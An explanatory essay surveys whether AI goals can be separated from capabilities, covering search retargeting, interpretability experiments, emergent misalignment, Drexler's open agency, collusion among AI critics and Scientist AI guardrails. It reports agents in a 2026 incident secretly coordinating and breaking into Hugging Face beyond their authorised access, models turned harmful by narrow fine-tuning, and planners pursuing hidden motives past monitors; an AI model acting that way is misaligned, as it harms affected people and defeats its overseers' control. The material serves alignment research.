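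Alignment researchers often divide their problem into *outer alignment*, which means choosing a target that would be good for a system to pursue, and *inner alignment*, which means making sure the trained system pursues that target rather than something that merely accompanied it during training. For example, if the pharmacy is the only room with a green door, a robot rewarded for reaching the pharmacy may learn to look for green doors. Wentworth claimed that retargeting would completely remove the inner alignment problem because developers would set the goal themselves instead of hoping that training produced it, though they would still have to choose the right target.

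He thought developers would probably have to write the target in the system's own concepts, since no single concept was likely to match it. They would also have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, before a system with the wrong goal became capable. Even then, he didn't think the method was reliable enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also thought that if his assumptions failed, many rival plans would fail too, and that a system without a retargetable search might not be very dangerous.

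### The debate with Rohin Shah

Alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied that the systems people worry about probably won't work by retargetable search. A model that can perform 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten or a million, but then its success depends mostly on which plans it generates. If the hospital robot generates ten routes that all end at the pharmacy, all ten will score zero when it gets a new destination.

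The two then argued about A*, a standard method for finding routes. A* explores the most promising point n first, where the most promising point has the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the distance travelled to reach n, and h(n) is an estimate, called a *heuristic*, of the distance still to go. Suppose the robot can go north or east:

| | Distance to next junction | Estimated distance from there to pharmacy | Estimated distance from there to laboratory |
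|---|---|---|---|
| North | 20 m | 30 m | 70 m |
| East | 20 m | 60 m | 25 m |

For the pharmacy, north scores 50 and east scores 80, so the search explores north first. If an engineer changes the destination to the laboratory but keeps the old heuristic, the search still explores north first, although north should now score 90 and east 45. Shah argued that retargeting A* requires a new heuristic as well as a new goal. He expected a powerful system's heuristics to be highly specialised and saw no clear way to replace them.

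Wentworth answered that a system can generate heuristics automatically by *relaxation*, which means dropping some of a problem's constraints. If the robot could drive through walls, the distance to any destination would be a straight line:

h(n) = √((x − x_goal)² + (y − y_goal)²)

Anyone can put the laboratory's coordinates into this formula. The heuristic depends on the kind of problem but not on the particular goal, and Wentworth expected general systems to contain many heuristics like it.

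Another commenter offered a harder case, the chess program Stockfish, which searches through possible moves but relies on specialised ways of judging whether a position is likely to win. Someone who wanted it to keep as many pawns as possible would find those judgements useless, and would have to recompute its tables of solved endgames. Wentworth accepted that most tasks reward specialisation, but thought that most of the danger would come from general systems. The commenter still expected a retargeted system to be much less efficient than one trained for its goal. Another participant thought this wouldn't matter if developers could retarget all the relevant systems. The inefficiency therefore matters more if retargeted systems have to compete with unedited ones.

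Late in the exchange, Shah and Wentworth realized they had been imagining different systems. Shah had in mind a single search with one fixed goal, and he expected training to fill that search with shortcuts for the goal. Wentworth had in mind a system that calls the same search repeatedly on smaller problems. His follow-up, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), gives the example of planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, which involves first finding a route to Sacramento or San Francisco. A search that handles such subproblems already has to accept new goals, and developers would retarget only the outermost search. Shah agreed that a trained system could plausibly work this way and that his efficiency argument didn't clearly apply to it, though he still expected search to play a smaller part than Wentworth did.

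The recursive argument gives good reason to expect a search that accepts many subgoals, but weaker reason to expect a replaceable final goal. Unlike the subgoals, the final goal may never change during training, so training could spread it through the system, as with the constant preferences discussed earlier. Shah raised a related doubt when he asked how anyone could remove the part that aims the search, and put a fixed concept in its place, without crippling the system.

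Shah also doubted that people could easily retarget an adult human, even with full access to the brain. Wentworth thought they basically could, although the result would be very unlike a normal person. He listed jobs that a colleague had taken on, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. These examples show that people can direct their planning at almost any task, but not that anyone could replace their ultimate goals. Someone who finds housing for 13 strangers still cares about their own friends, salary and sleep. Wentworth also thought that people mostly act from stored habits and seldom use their general search.

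Another comment on the post pointed out that some searches look for facts. A system might search for the most likely explanation of where a friend is this evening. If developers retargeted that search by mistake, the system would choose the explanation that best suited its goal and would end up with false beliefs. Developers would need to distinguish searches for plans from searches for facts before editing either.

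### Choosing a goal from what a system knows

Even a perfectly retargetable search needs a concept to aim at. *Alignment Targets and the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* considers a system with no concept of a human being, whose developers want it to keep at least one human alive. If it has the concepts "feathers" and "two-legged", they could define a human as a "featherless two-legged animal", as Plato supposedly did. But a plucked chicken also fits, so they would have to exclude chickens, and then every other non-human that fits. The description becomes very long unless the system shares most of our concepts.

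A concept can also be too fuzzy to serve as a goal, because a network learns its concepts only as precisely as training requires. Suppose nearly all the patients who recovered in a model's training records also went home. The model might have one concept for both recovering and going home, so a system aimed at "patients getting better" could succeed by sending everyone home. As in de Blanc's corridor, the original concept would not determine which one the developer had meant.

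Seth Herd is more optimistic in *Goals selected from learned knowledge*. He groups Wentworth's proposal with two others in which a system learns about the world by any method, and developers then choose its goal from the concepts it has learned. Herd contrasts this with reinforcement learning, where developers reward examples of good behaviour and hope that the right goal forms. He compares the difference to two ways of teaching an alien what kindness is. If someone showed it many kind acts, it might conclude that they were examples of charity. Reading the alien's mind and signalling "that!" when it was thinking of kindness would be more reliable.

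One proposal in Herd's group, from Steven Byrnes, applies to systems with a separate *critic*, a part that judges how good a situation or plan is. Developers would prompt the system to think about a goal, such as following its user's instructions. They would use interpretability tools to check that the right concept was active, then strengthen that concept's connections to the critic so that the critic rated it very highly. The other proposal applies to agents built on language models, where developers write the goal in ordinary language.

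Herd doesn't claim that the chosen concept will keep its meaning, since the way it functions may change if any part of the network continues to learn. He therefore favours a modest goal such as "do what I mean, and check with me", which would let people correct a poor choice later. His method also needs developers to pause training after the system has learned useful concepts but before it is capable enough to resist. He accepts that the method could fail if the system was already hiding its goals from the developers' tools.

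### The agent that looked for cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) looked for the goal of a much simpler system. Other researchers had trained a network with 3.5 million weights to find cheese in randomly generated mazes, always placing the cheese in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its skill in a new setting but uses it to pursue something its designers didn't intend.

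The network's choice depended on the maze. Using three measurements of distance, the researchers correctly predicted whether it would reach the cheese in 82.4 per cent of about 5,000 mazes, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it would. Straight-line distance to the cheese made a difference even after they controlled for path length. They concluded that the network had several goals, and that its surroundings determined which one it pursued.

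About halfway through the network is a layer with 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. By looking at the grids, the researchers found 11 channels whose activations marked the position of the cheese. To check that the network used this information, they replaced those activations with ones from another maze and looked at the network's most likely move at the point where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. The move changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carried mainly the cheese's position, but also some other information.

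The researchers then edited a single activation out of the layer's 32,768, raising it to 5.5. The network often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they took the probabilities p of the n moves that led directly to the chosen square and calculated their geometric mean:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

In mazes 13 squares wide, the average score was 0.647 when the researchers edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. With a probability of 0.647 for each move, the network would follow a ten-step path without a mistake only about 1.3 per cent of the time, though it could still arrive after a detour. It was harder to steer the network to squares far from its usual route to the top right. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network, which the researchers hadn't found, must also have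 tracked the cheese.

They described the network's goals as redundant, because several channels carried the same information, and distributed, because no one place contained it all. Other edits worked in only one direction. The researchers computed a vector from the difference in activations between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector made the network less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner attracted the network to the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the network away. If either vector had simply controlled how strongly the network was drawn to its target, both adding and subtracting it should have worked.

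It is also unclear whether these edits changed a goal. An activation that marks where the cheese is seems more like knowledge than a goal. The hospital robot would go to the laboratory if someone changed its destination from the pharmacy, but it would also go there if someone swapped the two labels on its map, because it would still be looking for the pharmacy. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as preventing the network from seeing the cheese, which is consistent with a change in knowledge. Looking inside the network gave them much better control than watching its behaviour would have, but it didn't settle whether they had changed a belief or a goal.

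### Grafting weights in Craftax

*Searching for Goals*, a blog post inspired by Wentworth's proposal, used Craftax, a game that seemed more likely to require planning. Craftax is two-dimensional and similar to Minecraft, and an agent in it has to survive, gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. The agent had about 5 million weights and had trained for a billion steps.

The author first used *linear probes*, which are simple formulas trained to read one fact from a network's activations. The probes predicted very accurately which of several possible goals the agent was pursuing. But probes given only the agent's raw observation did just as well. In Craftax the surroundings and the agent's possessions often make it obvious what to do next, so a probe could be accurate without having found a goal. Adding the probes' directions to the activations didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

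Without the comparison, the probes' accuracy would have looked like a positive result. But the negative result is not conclusive, because a linear probe can miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form.

The author then tried changing the agent's weights. He or she trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps with different rewards, for example only for killing cows, and penalized large changes to the weights. The weights that had changed most in each copy were then transplanted into the original agent. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01 to 1 per cent of the total, was enough to make the original do as well at the new task as the fully retrained copy. The resulting agents hunted cows, made torches or built bridges across water.

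The author doesn't think the agent has a general place for goals, though transplanting the weights may look like replacing a goal module. Each set of weights was specific to one goal, and no common set could be used to specify any goal. The transplanted weights may have only strengthened reflexes the agent already had, such as attacking a nearby cow. Overall, the author interprets the agent as having "goal-conditioned reflexes" that people can partly retarget, but no long-range planning that they could aim at a new goal.

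The method also needs a retrained copy of the agent for every new goal. To send its robot to the laboratory, a hospital would have to retrain a second robot to go there, then copy a few hundred of its settings into the first. The hospital could conveniently store goals this way, but creating a new one would not be easy. The author suggests that agents based on language models might be easier to retarget, because their training text covers so many subjects that they may already have learned goals of almost any kind.

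Some trained agents plan. *Searching for Goals* describes work by Taufeeque and colleagues and by Bush and colleagues on a game-playing agent with no built-in planning program. Inside its network they found a *bidirectional search*, which works forwards from the present situation and backwards from the goal until the two meet. This is evidence for Wentworth's assumption that training can produce search. But retargeting wasn't feasible in that agent's environment, so the work can't show whether a search learned for one goal can be redirected to another.

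### Choosing a task and moving an arm

Robot models are a more promising place to look for separation, because some have two connected networks. A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. In several of these models, one network processes the images and words, and another, called the action expert, generates the movements. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) studied five such models and one control model that doesn't use language, in more than 420,000 trials, nearly all in simulation.

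Researchers recorded a model's activations during one task, then inserted them when the model was given a different scene and instructions for a different task. If the activations encoded the goal "pick up the cup", the model should have found the cup in the new scene. When they inserted activations into the action expert of a model called π0.5, the robot repeated the movements of the recorded task in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 trials, moving to where the objects had been before, whatever was there now. The effect was much weaker in two other models, at 52.1 and 57.0 per cent.

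The researchers repeated the test on a real robot arm. With the inserted activations, the arm performed the recorded task instead of the one in its instructions in all 26 trials for one pair of tasks, and in 18 of 26 with the tasks reversed. They then moved the target object 10 to 15 centimetres. With the activations inserted, the arm still went to the old position in all 50 trials, even when this meant grasping at the air or picking up the wrong block. Without them, it went to the new position. The activations evidently specified a path to a fixed place rather than a goal such as holding the block.

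The evidence of a goal was better on the image-and-language side. In a small model called SmolVLA, inserting activations into the action expert made the robot reach for the wrong places, while inserting them into the image-and-language network mostly made it stall. In π0.5, a probe identified the task with 76.4 per cent accuracy from the image-and-language network and 62.6 per cent from the action expert. The most direct test was to give a model no instruction and edit its activations where the instruction would have been. This restored the right choice of task in four of the five models, but only when the edit was for the right task. The fifth model has no separate image-and-language pathway.

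Grant and colleagues conclude that the image-and-language network selects the goal and the action expert generates the movement. Of these experiments, this one probably comes closest to finding a goal module, but the designers had already divided the network in two. The image-and-language network also selects among tasks the robot has practised. The action expert's movements were tied to particular positions, so the robot would have few skills for pursuing a new goal.

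The written instruction did not reliably determine the goal either. Probes could identify the kind of instruction each model had received with over 99 per cent accuracy, but most of the models largely ignored the instruction when the scene made the task obvious. A network can therefore represent a goal clearly without pursuing it. With no instruction, one model completed 96 per cent of tasks when the object in view made the task obvious, but only 12 per cent when the same scene allowed several tasks. When the researchers told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials.

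### Is a direction a goal?

In language models, researchers usually look for directions in the activations, like the steering directions that transferred between models in the last section. A *persona vector* is a direction that corresponds to a character trait, such as malice or a tendency to flatter. To find one, researchers have the model answer questions while showing the trait and again while avoiding it, then subtract the average activations without the trait from the average with it. If the averages are (2, 1) with flattery and (0, 1) without it, the vector is (2, 0). Adding the vector to the activations should increase flattery, and subtracting it should reduce it. Researchers can also monitor activations along the vector during training for signs that the trait is growing.

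A direction that changes a model's behaviour isn't necessarily a goal. It might change what the model believes about its situation, as the edits in the maze may have done, or only strengthen a habit. One way to test for a goal is to block the usual route to an outcome. If builders close the left-hand corridor, a robot with the goal of reaching the laboratory will take a detour, but one that only has a habit of turning left won't. The maze network passed a version of this test by reaching the edited spot in mazes with different layouts. The robot arm with inserted activations failed because it went to the old position even after the object had moved. A comparable test for a persona vector would be whether a model steered towards flattery finds new ways to please someone who dislikes compliments.

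Herd doubts that present language models have goals in the same strong sense as people. He says people have a steering system that explicitly represents goals, and he thinks language models lack one. Adding a direction is not his preferred method because it doesn't select a goal for a planner to pursue. A commenter on his post estimated that steering methods usually work only about 70 per cent of the time on kinds of behaviour they weren't developed for. That could be useful for adjusting a model's tone, but it is far too unreliable for setting a powerful agent's goal.

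### Narrow training with broad effects

If a language model kept its goals separate from its skills, developers should be able to train a skill without changing the goals. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a case where this failed. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several language models on programming examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but they also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful responses to prompts unrelated to programming. This effect, called *emergent misalignment*, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in a 32-billion-weight coding model from the Qwen family.

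The change didn't occur when the researchers trained models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, for instance as material for a lesson. So learning to write the flawed code can't by itself explain the change. It seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant. Someone who adds a security flaw to a program without warning the user is careless or malicious, but writing the same flaw for a security class is helpful.

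This could mean that the models have something like a goal module. If insecure code, insults and bad advice all depend on one shared representation of what kind of assistant the model is, a small change to that representation would affect all of them. Researchers might be able to find that representation, perhaps as a persona vector, and correct it. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead describes narrow fine-tuning as eroding the model's safety training. If so, the bad behaviour may be what remains when that training weakens, with no new goal behind it.

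Either way, a model's skills aren't cleanly separated from its broader conduct. Parnas wanted a change inside one module to leave the others untouched, but here training on a few programming habits changed how the models treated people in unrelated conversations. The educational examples show that the damage isn't inevitable, but to avoid it a developer would have to know in advance which details of the training data will shape the model's character. Someone who fine-tunes a model for a narrow job therefore has to test its conduct outside that job too, which a separate goal module was supposed to make unnecessary.

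## Would a system of separate modules be safer?

If a goal is hard to find inside a trained network, developers could build the system from parts whose jobs they know in advance. Such a system would probably be easier to inspect and correct than a single network, as supporters of this approach expect. But difficult work seems to require at least one very capable part, and people would still have to trust that part or check its output.

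### Intelligence modules

In *Intelligence modules*, a short post from 2015, Stuart Armstrong described an idea he credited to Drexler. An AI system would consist of clearly marked pieces, either physical or in software. One would contain the motivation, and others would estimate probabilities, model the outside world and understand language. People could then use each part by itself. For example, a hospital could use the probability estimator to estimate how likely a drug was to work, without involving the whole system's goals. People could also reduce each part to a smaller version that is easier to understand. In one scenario, an opaque AI system designs its own successor in this form.

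Armstrong worried that a part might contain more than its label suggests. For example, a general intelligence that wanted to understand language would make an excellent language module. It would pass every language test, and nobody would know that it could also make plans. He also worried that a part might work perfectly, but only in the system it came from, like the robot map that measured distance in turns of one robot's wheels.

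Drexler's main remedy was to require each module to be as short a program as its purpose allows. A language module with a hidden planner contains code it doesn't need, so a shorter module without the planner should exist. This fails if the shortest way to understand language is to be generally intelligent. It also makes the other problem worse, because a very short module will rely on every quirk of the parts around it. For example, if the map happens to list corridors alphabetically, a planner can be a few lines shorter by relying on that order. Armstrong therefore suggested slightly altering the other modules and introducing bugs, so that a module would pass only if it still worked after such changes.

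Another remedy is to require that a module be *distant* from other abilities, meaning that much of its program would have to change before it could do anything else. A general intelligence whose goal is to understand language fails this test, because changing the goal is enough to make it do something else. A simple grammar checker passes, since turning it into a planner would mean rewriting almost all of it. In a stricter version, an imagined AI system with the opposite motivation may flip a fixed number of bits in the module. The module passes only if this opponent still can't use it as the starting point for a system of its own.

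Armstrong didn't say how to measure distance, and he described the post as the beginning of a definition. Today's language models would probably fail on most measures of distance. A small adapter is often enough to adapt a model to a new task, and fine-tuning on insecure code changed how some models treated people in general. A language model used as a language module would be close to what Armstrong feared.

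### Drexler's AI services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposed thinking of advanced AI as a large collection of services, such as translation, design, testing and the development of new services. He no longer relied on keeping the parts narrow. Together, the services could eventually do any task people want done, without any part having to be an agent with goals for the world as a whole.

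This proposal limits each module's task but not its knowledge. Drexler's example is machine translation. A good translator has to know about history, sport and chemistry, but it only takes in text and returns a translation, and its training rewards nothing else. He expected developers to divide expertise between modules in whatever way worked best, and he expected the boundaries to be too soft to serve as safety barriers. He also thought that practical tasks have natural limits, because people who order a service want it finished within a budget and by a deadline.

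One of the services could predict whether people would approve of an event. It would learn from news, fiction, law and other records of people reacting to what others do. In the delivery robot's formula, this approval model would be a rough substitute for the goal module G, and a separate world model W would predict the events. Drexler notes that if the world model doesn't predict a side effect, the approval model can't evaluate it. The approval model can still reject a plan whose intended result is bad.

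Drexler accepted that AI services would bring their own risks. They could help someone build a dangerous agent, or help people who already intend harm. He also expected a collection of services to show some of the tendencies people fear in a single agent, such as self-preservation, even if no part of the collection planned it. Useful software, for example, survives because people keep using it. He compared this to the way an economy acquires resources, and thought it was a mistake to treat such a tendency as a will.

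### The open agency model

In a later post, Drexler described how separate systems could handle a large project, an arrangement he calls an *open agency*. Suppose a hospital wants shorter waits in its emergency department. The managers give that goal as a prompt to several models, which produce many different plans. Other models compare the plans and look for faults. The managers choose one plan and discard the rest. Further systems then carry it out in small steps, each with a budget and a deadline, while monitors report whether the plan needs to change.

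| | Single agent | Open agency |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | inside the agent, possibly including a goal of gaining power | prompts that people write |
| Plans | inside the agent, and possibly secret | proposals that other systems and people can compare |
| Actions | the agent acts for itself | several systems each take small steps |
| Control | people confront one powerful agent | independent checks lead to changes in the plan |

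An agent might resist people who want to change its goal, whereas people can give a planning model in an open agency a new goal by changing its prompt. Drexler thinks that single agents may be fine for playing board games or driving cars, and that open agencies suit work like building a factory or developing a drug, which people already divide among many specialists.

The plans have to be clear enough for other systems to carry out, so people have a reasonable chance of understanding them too. People can also reject any plan that is poorly explained. A commenter on a related post objected that AI systems writing to each other in ordinary language would start to encode things that human readers couldn't see. Drexler agreed that ordinary words don't guarantee understanding. He was willing to let the planning models exchange messages that nobody can read, as long as the final plan consists of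 concrete actions.

He also stressed that the open agency model describes roles, not the systems that fill them. One very capable model could fill every role, with a different prompt for each. *Intelligence modules* proposed keeping general intelligence out of the parts, while an open agency allows it in the parts and relies on the arrangement around them for safety.

### Soares's objection

The AI-risk researcher Nate Soares expects any attempt to split AI into services to fail in one of two ways. Either the split loses the core of intelligence and the services can't do anything that matters, or one of them has so much general intelligence that it contains the whole alignment problem. For example, a company might divide the search for a new antibiotic into reading papers, proposing molecules and testing them. If the module that proposes molecules can only recombine known drugs, it may find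 nothing useful. If it can work out new biology, the company has to ask what else it can work out and what goals it is pursuing.

Drexler replied that this confuses his services model with his argument about collusion, which doesn't limit how intelligent any part may be. He argues that, under conditions that are quite natural to set up, even superintelligent systems would have trouble cooperating to deceive people.

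The researcher known as davidad, who proposed an open agency architecture of his own, accepted more of the objection. In his design, people and AI systems first write a formal model of the world and exact requirements for what should happen in it. A later step does the engineering, and davidad agreed that this step would contain as much general intelligence as Soares feared. He would direct it with the formal requirements and test its output by *model checking*, in which a program looks for situations that the formal model allows but that break a requirement.

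davidad also didn't mind the charge of avoiding the central problem, if that problem is to build a system that humanity could happily defer to forever. He called his plan a compromise, made because time is short and the theory isn't ready. A commenter answered that the central problem is less ambitious than that. It is to build a system that learns a lot that people don't know, enough to do something impressive, without killing them. The commenter also warned that plans of this kind risk moving the source of large effects from one box to another, as in a shell game. davidad's answer was that his plan needs little new science, and that most of the new thinking would be engineering, where the checks apply.

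Soares's objection is strong against any scheme in which the modules are safe because they are narrow. Drexler and davidad both accept at least one very capable part, so the safety of their designs depends on how well people can check its work. A model checker can't find a harm that the formal model leaves out, and davidad concedes that people would struggle to build that model without help. Drexler would have other AI systems do the checking, and it is unclear whether they would side with people or with the system they check.

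### Could the parts collude?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argued that designers can make collusion between question-answering systems very difficult. He listed conditions that help a group to deceive people together, conditions that hinder it, and ordinary design choices that produce the second kind:

| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if | Design choice |
|---|---|---|
| there are few systems | there are many | ask several systems to propose answers |
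| some of them are enough | it fails unless all take part | add critics, any one of which can expose a false answer |
| they have similar histories and aims | they differ or compete | set proposers and critics against each other |
| they decide repeatedly and can observe each other | each decides once, mostly unobserved | use fixed copies that keep no memory between problems |
| they all know these facts | they lack much of this knowledge | give each system only what its task requires |

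A group of AI critics is much more likely to expose a deceptive plan if the critics differ enough to fail independently. Suppose each of ten critics has a 30 per cent chance of exposing the plan. If their chances are independent, all ten will miss it only about 3 per cent of the time (0.7 to the power 10). If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot or motive, they may all miss it 70 per cent of the time, and adding more copies won't help. An open agency that uses one model for every role saves money but loses much of this protection.

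Some researchers imagine superintelligent systems that barely communicate, yet deduce each other's existence and choose to cooperate. Drexler replies that systems this clever would also deduce that some of the others are specialists, competitors and judges, and so would see that joint deception is risky or impossible.

The best-documented case of supposedly separate AI systems coordinating occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, which evaluates advanced AI, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes agents in that year's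 incidents as coordinating towards goals that nobody had specified.

This tests Drexler's claim only in part, because the agents had no distinct roles. OpenAI hadn't assigned any of them to criticise the others, so none had the job of exposing the plan. They were presumably also very similar. The attack went ahead although about 500 agents stayed out, so having many systems is evidently little protection when some of them are enough to carry out an attack.

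The incident does count against Drexler's assumption that developers can control what information reaches each system, since the agents communicated in a way their developers hadn't intended. A better test of his claim would give different models opposing roles and a chance to communicate in secret, then measure how often the critics kept quiet.

### Scientist AI

Bengio himself proposes leaving out the goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes *Scientist AI*, a system that explains the world without trying to change it. Its world model produces theories that explain the data, and its *inference machine* uses them to answer questions with probabilities. Scientist AI is W without G in the robot's formula. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues) describes agency as resting on intelligence, goals and *affordances*,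 the ways a system can affect the world, and proposes a system with a great deal of intelligence and as little as possible of the other two.

Such a system could speed up research, including research on building more advanced AI safely. It could also act as a *guardrail* that checks what an AI agent proposes to do and blocks anything too dangerous. A later version of the design gives an exact rule for this. If p is the predicted probability of harm from an action, and q is the probability of harm from doing nothing, the guardrail blocks the action when

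log(p/(1 − p)) − log(q/(1 − q)) > α

Suppose q is 0.1 per cent and α is 2. The guardrail blocks an action with a 1 per cent chance of harm, which scores 2.3, but allows one with a 0.5 per cent chance, which scores 1.6. People choose α and decide what counts as harm, so these judgements stay outside the system that makes the predictions.

The main advance of 2026 is a formal argument that this system, now called the Predictor, is unlikely to develop goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bases the argument on two features of the Predictor's training. One is that the training data separates facts from what people say. For example, if a company states that its product is safe, the data records only that the company said so on a certain date (*AI Safety*, 2026). The Predictor then has to treat "the product is safe" as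 one possible explanation of the statement. Another might be that the company wants to sell the product. The aim is for the Predictor to learn to explain why people say things, whereas an ordinary language model learns to write like them.

The other feature is *consequence invariance*: training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Suppose a predictor forecasts that a bank will fail, customers withdraw their money in response, and the bank fails. Rewarding this success would encourage forecasts that come true because people believe them. Developers are also not allowed to choose between versions of the Predictor by comparing their errors after release. They are allowed to record the bank's failure as an ordinary fact in the data for a later training run.

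Bengio, Richardson and colleagues then prove an upper limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

probability ≤ C × R

They sort all possible Predictors into bands according to how well they meet the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the weights are random, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of training a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

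They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would usually require many wrong answers that fit together. If a harmful plan needed the guardrail to miss 20 separate dangers, and each miss independently had a one-in-ten chance, all 20 would happen together once in 10²⁰ attempts. But one hidden goal could cause all the misses, as with the ten identical critics. The theorem accounts for this possibility through C, which would then have to be very large. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that C should be small because training doesn't directly encourage such a goal. This is plausible, but the Predictor's safety depends on the size of C, which the theorem doesn't establish.

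The proof also doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, agents built on top of the Predictor, and groups of interacting Predictors. It measures danger by what someone could reasonably infer from the data, so it gives no protection against hazards the data doesn't reveal.

Scientist AI is still far from finished. The 2026 paper lists what the program that sorts facts from statements must do, but doesn't provide the program. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), an announcement from the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop the system, proposes experiments to test the assumptions. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an article from November 2026, still describes the system as one that researchers are building. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that the long-term plan is to train the system from scratch, and that methods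 that aim for safety by design mostly depart from how developers train leading models. Testing the system at full scale would therefore be expensive.

### Ulterior motives

A part that makes plans may also pursue aims that nobody gave it. A harmless example is the delivery robot's preference for the shortest route, which came from its planner. Suppose that forty plans would shorten a hospital's waiting times equally well, and the planning model always proposes the ones that make the hospital more dependent on the model. Someone inspecting the goal module would find nothing wrong.

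Drexler and Bengio disagree about how readily a model would acquire such a motive. Drexler points out that a language model trained only to predict text gets no reward for changing the world, and he thinks it has no preference about the world's future. It can still play a character who has such a preference, and its training text includes many stories of AI systems that seize power. He also sees a slower outside pressure toward such a motive, because people keep and copy the systems whose results they like.

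Bengio thinks that learning to imitate people may be enough to instil human drives such as self-preservation, and that rewarding a model for answers people like makes this problem worse. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* says that training models to please people trains them to "care" about the effects of their outputs, and that this causes both flattery and unintended goals. On either view, the most worrying planner is one that learned from the results of its own plans. Any habit that raised its score on every task would become a constant preference that changing the prompt wouldn't remove.

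An open agency deals with this by using several planners and independent critics, which works only to the extent that they differ from one another. Scientist AI is meant to expose hidden motives by requiring the Predictor, on harder questions, to state the claims its answer depends on and give each one a probability. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that a hidden agent would either appear in these explanations or have to keep a long series of errors consistent. They admit that the Predictor might hold beliefs it can't express in words, and that this part of the problem remains open.

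### A guard good enough to trust

Many proposals leave a powerful AI system as it is and add a separate safety module, or guardrail. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says that a guardrail must be "at least as smart" as the agent it monitors. A weaker guardrail might approve a plan because it didn't understand what the plan involved.

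*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some AI models no efficient external filter can reliably tell harmful prompts or outputs from harmless ones. The paper also questions the purpose of adding a separate guard. A guard weaker than the agent will miss things, and if the guard is just as capable and costs about as much to run, it isn't clear why anyone would use the untrusted agent at all.

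One answer is that judging a plan takes less work than finding one. A guard can assess a plan with a single question, but using it to find a good plan might mean asking about thousands of candidates. A trained agent has already done much of that search, and in general separating knowledge from goals means giving up that head start. So a guard could know as much as the agent and still be a slow replacement for it. People will also go on building agents whatever LawZero does, and they could add a guard to an existing agent. *AI Safety* treats Scientist AI as this kind of guard, one of several checks that don't all fail together.

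But Bengio, Richardson and colleagues partly accept the idea of a replacement. In their design, an ordinary, human-readable program would query the Predictor and take any actions the system needs. If the Predictor were good enough, developers could build a whole agent this way and do without the untrusted one. That would be more attractive than a guardrail, but the proof doesn't cover the new agent, which would need its own safety argument. LawZero says it is still researching such extensions.

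### Should prediction be separate from control?

All these proposals separate the part that predicts from the part that decides and acts. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* questions how far developers should take this separation. In animals, prediction evolved to improve control of the body, and the brain constantly corrects its predictions using the results of its actions. Language models first learn to predict text, and engineers connect them to tools afterwards. The text interface between the model and its tools may not convey everything the model needs to know about its own situation.

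The paper describes two responses. Developers can keep the modules strongly separated and leave decisions to people, as with AI services and Scientist AI, or they can train *integrated agents* that learn to manage their own memory, choose when to stop and recover from mistakes. Integrated agents might cope better with surprises because they learn from the results of their own actions. But they are harder to audit, because outsiders can see fewer of the important decisions.

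This part of the argument conflicts with the 2026 version of Scientist AI, which forbids the kind of feedback that integrated agents depend on. The conflict is only partial, because the Predictor can still learn about consequences from records, including records of what followed its own earlier answers. But it has to wait for the next training run to do so, while an integrated agent can adjust as it acts. The delay probably matters a great deal for a task like catching a falling cup, but little for judging a drug trial.

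Leaving decisions to people doesn't remove the risk either. A system that only gives advice can still influence what its users believe and which options they consider. Busy staff, such as a hospital manager with fifty plans a day to review, may also start approving whatever it recommends, until they control the outcome in name only.

Developers also have a commercial reason to combine the parts, because training a whole system together often works better than training its parts separately. Drexler answers that this lesson applies to how models are trained, not how they are used. A single model trained in the simplest way can still fill ten separate roles, using ten prompts and some extra computing. The experiments on combined modules had mixed results. Joint training on all the same data beat FlexOlmo, but fine-tuning the whole model didn't beat WeAct's separate adapters.

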